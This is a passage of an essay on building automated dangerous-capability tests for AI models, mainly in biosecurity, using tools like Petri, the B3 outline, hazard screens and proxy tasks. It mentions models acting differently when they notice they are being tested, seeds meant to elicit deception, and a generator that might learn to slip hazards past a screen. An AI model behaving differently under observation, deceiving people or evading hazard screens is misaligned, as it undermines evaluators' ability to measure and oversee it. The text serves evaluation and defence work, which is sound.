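The 2026 versions neither repeat nor withdraw these findings. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that people still come up with the ideas, and that brainstorming takes up most of the time spent developing seeds. The team also found that the questioning model filled gaps in vague seeds with unrealistic details, which they often fixed by adding background. Anthropic handed the tool to the non-profit Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to the documentation for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*,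 every test still starts from a seed, and the tool comes with more than 170 of them.

*AlphaPetri*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to automate writing the seeds as well. Its program repeatedly altered and combined seeds and kept those that worked best. Of 15 seeds it produced to bring out deception in the model Kimi K2, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 of 15 human-written ones. With so few seeds, the program's true success rate could be from about 8% to 55%. The human seeds also came from *Petri*'s general collection, which covers much more than deception, and one of the models that wrote the new seeds also judged the results. These results justify repeating the experiment on a larger scale, but not replacing human seed writers yet.

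The outline that Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group made for B3 is the most detailed published example of one made by people. Ackerman and colleagues began with a draft, which ten biosecurity specialists corrected. The corrected outline had 9 categories and 27 elements. The same specialists then listed what an attacker would have to do for each element. They left out anything common to other kinds of terrorism and favoured requirements likely to hold for at least five years. This gave 117 tasks.

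Seven specialists and eight people without biological training then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. The team included the untrained writers because many attackers would also lack expertise. At least three people worked on each task, and five on those where AI seemed likely to help most. They produced 2,991 questions, which the team cut to 1,361 by removing duplicates, questions too easy to answer without AI and questions about terrorism in general. To turn these into test prompts, the team drew on a web-based writing exercise, red-teaming and existing test sets.

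A model could take over much of that last stage. It would receive one task at a time, write prompts for it and vary their wording, the imagined user's level or the organism. It would never need the ordered list of 117 tasks, which the team restricts to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. The model would not search freely for new threats, and no single conversation that might leak would contain the whole outline. However, the pipeline would find nothing outside the outline.

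Some test variations can be generated without a language model. Meta's private cyber test has 12 templates, each for a different type of attack or defence. Each template can produce many challenges by rearranging the target program's memory. This stops a model from passing with a memorised answer, but the test still covers only 12 kinds of problem.

### Leaving the generator's safeguards in place

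Under a tester exemption, a provider lifts its filters for a verified tester, who uses the ordinary model to generate probes. This would recover many of the probes lost in general biology, where filters caused most of the refusals that Wintermute and colleagues measured. It would also avoid the need to make or distribute a helpful-only model.

The tester would still be unable to cover topics that the model is trained to refuse, as happened to SecureBio. Another problem is that current exemptions cover people and organisations, and a pipeline could send more requests in a day than a biologist sends in a year. A provider could instead approve a particular pipeline and its outline, set a maximum number of requests and an end date, and investigate any request outside the outline. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, so testers without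 an exemption risk being cut off in the middle of a test.

A tester can also pair an ordinary generator with an unrestricted subject. The test can then measure the subject's full capability, while the generator's safeguards limit what goes into the questions and scoring rules. The current version of *Petri* allows this pairing because users choose the questioning model, the subject and the judge separately.

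Deployed models can act as the questioner in at least some tests. In the first *Petri* study, Anthropic used five of them as questioners on 111 human-written seeds, some of which tested whether the subject would cooperate with misuse. But Claude Sonnet often declined to write adversarial seeds for *AlphaPetri*. The models in the first study may have been more willing because Anthropic's staff had already decided what they should ask about. If so, an expert outline would also reduce refusals.

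An ordinary generator would still avoid the most hazardous topics, which would bias the archive towards milder tasks. It might also stop working when it reads an unrestricted subject's answers. The program could pass back only whether the subject succeeded, but the generator would then have less information for adjusting the difficulty. The subject's answers would be just as dangerous, so the tester would need to protect or delete them.

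### Screening inside the loop

A pipeline can check each probe before storing it or sending it to the subject. Anthropic added a similar check to *Petri* in January 2026, but it screens for realism rather than hazard. A classifier checks each message from the questioning model and triggers a rewrite if the message is too implausible. Claude models under test then remarked less often that they were being tested. The median drop was 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% when the team also rewrote the seeds.

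A hazard screen could also check each probe before it enters the archive. This would cost far less than having experts read the whole archive afterwards, and it would keep hazardous probes out of the material the generator uses to write later ones.

Asking the generator to rewrite a flagged draft is riskier when the screen is looking for hazards. If the screen misses 2% of hazardous drafts and the misses are independent, five tries at the same idea give a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) that at least one draft gets through. The generator could also learn to write hazards that the screen doesn't recognise. It would be safer to discard a flagged draft, record its topic and move on.

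Screening can also weaken a test in ways that are hard to see. After Anthropic's changes, several models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models missed them. A hazard screen could similarly remove the step that made a task difficult.

Like the setups that Wintermute and colleagues tested, an ordinary model used as the screen would probably throw out many harmless virology tasks and let through some dangerous ones written in bland language.

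### Keeping the scores and deleting the tasks

After a run, a tester can delete the tasks and answers and keep only the results. The records in *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models give harmful biomedical answers under pressure, would suit this approach. Each record has codes for the type of risk, the scenario, the style of persuasion and the wording, along with a cleaned-up description of the aim. The text of the prompt and the answer can be blacked out, so researchers can compare models by scenario or type of risk without reading the prompts.

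Scores by group show more than a single total. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of two models that answer 40 and 50 out of 100 questions correctly. The totals are fairly similar, but the first model might get 4 out of 10 in every group, while the second gets every question right in five groups and none in the other five.

Deleting the tasks makes it harder to compare one model with the next. If two models can each pass half of all such tasks, but each is tested on a different set of 100, their scores could differ by 14 percentage points by chance. Giving both models the same tasks would remove the part of this difference that comes from one set being harder.

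If a tester deletes the tasks after scoring, they can't look for a faulty scoring rule later, so an independent reviewer would have to check a sample first. The novelty filter also needs a record of earlier tasks. The program could keep only their embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to compare them, but someone can sometimes reconstruct much of a text from its embedding. Deleting the tasks also leaves the scores, which could help an attacker choose a model.

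### The designs side by side

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Hazard it removes | Coverage it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy tasks | Experts' list of harmless stand-ins | Harmless questions and scores | Most of the danger in the archive, and the need for an unrestricted generator | Knowledge specific to dangerous agents |
| Expert outline with model variation | Outline and example probes | Many versions of each task | Free search for new threats | Anything outside the outline |
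| Tester exemption | Verified account and an ordinary model without filters | Probes that filters would have blocked | Helpful-only models in testers' hands | Topics that the model still refuses |
| Ordinary generator, unrestricted subject | Threats that an ordinary model will write about | Milder probes and uninhibited answers | Most dangerous questions and scoring rules | The most hazardous topics |
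| Screening in the loop | Draft probes | An archive without the flagged ones | Storing recognisable hazards and building on them | Harmless tasks with alarming words |
| Scores only | Results of any run | Scores by group | Leaked tasks and answers | Repeat tests and later checks for errors |

Proxy tasks reduce the harm from a leak the most, but their scores are also the least certain to reflect ability on the dangerous version. An exemption keeps the test closest to the real subject but does little to make the archive less hazardous. A tester who can use only one of these designs should probably choose the expert outline, because it helps with refusals and realism as well as hazard. The outline works best when it describes proxy tasks.

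### An example: laboratory troubleshooting

Troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed, is a good subject for proxy tests because it takes much the same skill in harmless and dangerous work. Testers care about it because many people with no laboratory experience would probably get stuck there. McCaslin and colleagues' sample report text includes a virology troubleshooting test that leaves out pathogens people have used as weapons, and the imaginary developer in the sample still considers it informative.

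An ordinary model can write these questions by inserting errors into published protocols, as o3 did for OpenAI. Each question comes with its answer because the model made the error. Two tests that Meta used, ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, have this form, and BioLP-Bench also includes changes that make no difference, which the tested model should ignore. A specialist would have to check a sample of the questions, since the generator could easily insert an "error" that wouldn't spoil the experiment.

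Meta's results allow a rough check of whether scores on harmless troubleshooting questions predict scores on questions about dangerous pathogens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SecureBio's test of general molecular biology, Meta's protocol test with low-risk organisms, and SecureBio's test on high-priority human pathogens.

| Model | Molecular biology | Low-risk stand-ins | Human pathogens |
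|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.4 | 50.3 | 48.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.8 | 46.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 38.5 | 51.0 | 33.2 |
| Code World Model | 32.7 | 43.6 | 31.2 |

The molecular biology test puts the four models in the same order as the pathogen test, and its scores account for about 91% of the variation in the pathogen scores. Scores on Meta's stand-ins account for only about 20%, and Qwen3-Coder comes first on them but third on the pathogens. Four models are far too few to settle anything, and the margins of error are up to nine points. SecureBio's two tests also share a format, which could explain some of the match. Still, choosing organisms that resemble dangerous ones does not necessarily make a proxy better.

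The other designs do unevenly well on troubleshooting:

- **An expert outline** fits well. Specialists choose the techniques and supply the protocols, and the model varies the errors. Meta got nearly seven questions from each of its protocols.
- **Exemptions** would matter even for harmless questions, because some models also refuse a lot of ordinary molecular biology.
- **An unrestricted subject with an ordinary generator** is probably at its best here. The subject doesn't refuse, and its answers about harmless protocols are safe to keep.
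- **Screening** is at its worst, because ordinary laboratory work is full of the words that trigger filters.
- **Deleting the questions** costs little, because the tester can keep the protocols and have the model insert new errors.

These methods would miss problems that arise only with a dangerous organism. A tester could have specialists write a small private test of those problems and run it on each major model. If its scores stopped tracking the automated test scores, the tester would know that the automated tests were no longer a good proxy.

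### Leaving the most dangerous fields to people

There is a good case for not automating test writing at all in some fields, such as the design of new pathogens. The number of tasks can be small enough for people to write them by hand, as they did for B3. A generator would save only the work of writing, because specialists would still have to check the tasks. A specialist can also choose not to write down a new way to cause harm, while a pipeline would record it before anybody could decide. Secrecy law probably rules out automation for nuclear weapons.

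An obvious objection is that people miss what they don't think to ask, and Ackerman and colleagues largely concede this. They have to reason from past cases because, as far as they know, nobody who develops these tests has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. They add that attackers may be more motivated than test writers to find an unusual route. The study's untrained writers probably asked some questions that specialists would not have, but only about tasks that the ten specialists had already listed, so any task missing from the list got no questions.

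This is a real weakness, but it is unclear that a generator would do better. Automated Capability Discovery found surprising abilities in harmless subjects, but there seems to be no public example of a generator finding a real danger that specialists had overlooked. *AlphaPetri* aimed for discoveries that would surprise experts, and the seeds in its pilot roughly matched human-written ones. *Petri*'s finding about poor invention is a year old, however, and newer models may have improved. If a generator did produce a surprising idea about a weapon, a specialist would have to check whether it was true, and that might be the most dangerous step.

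A compromise is to let the generator search freely in harmless neighbouring fields, such as plant breeding or industrial fermentation, and have vetted specialists read the surprising results. If they worried about what the same ability could do in a dangerous field, they would write that test themselves. This depends on surprising abilities carrying over between fields. Liu and colleagues give some reason for caution, since the models they tested were weaker at new reasoning than at well-documented methods. Specialists should therefore pay more attention to unexpected reasoning than to unexpected knowledge.

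The specialists could also keep count of the dangerous abilities their outline missed but that were discovered in other ways, such as through a harmless search or a real incident. If the count stayed near zero for several years, the case for automating testing in these fields would be weak. If it kept rising, the specialists would need help, and the risks of an unrestricted generator might start to look worth taking.
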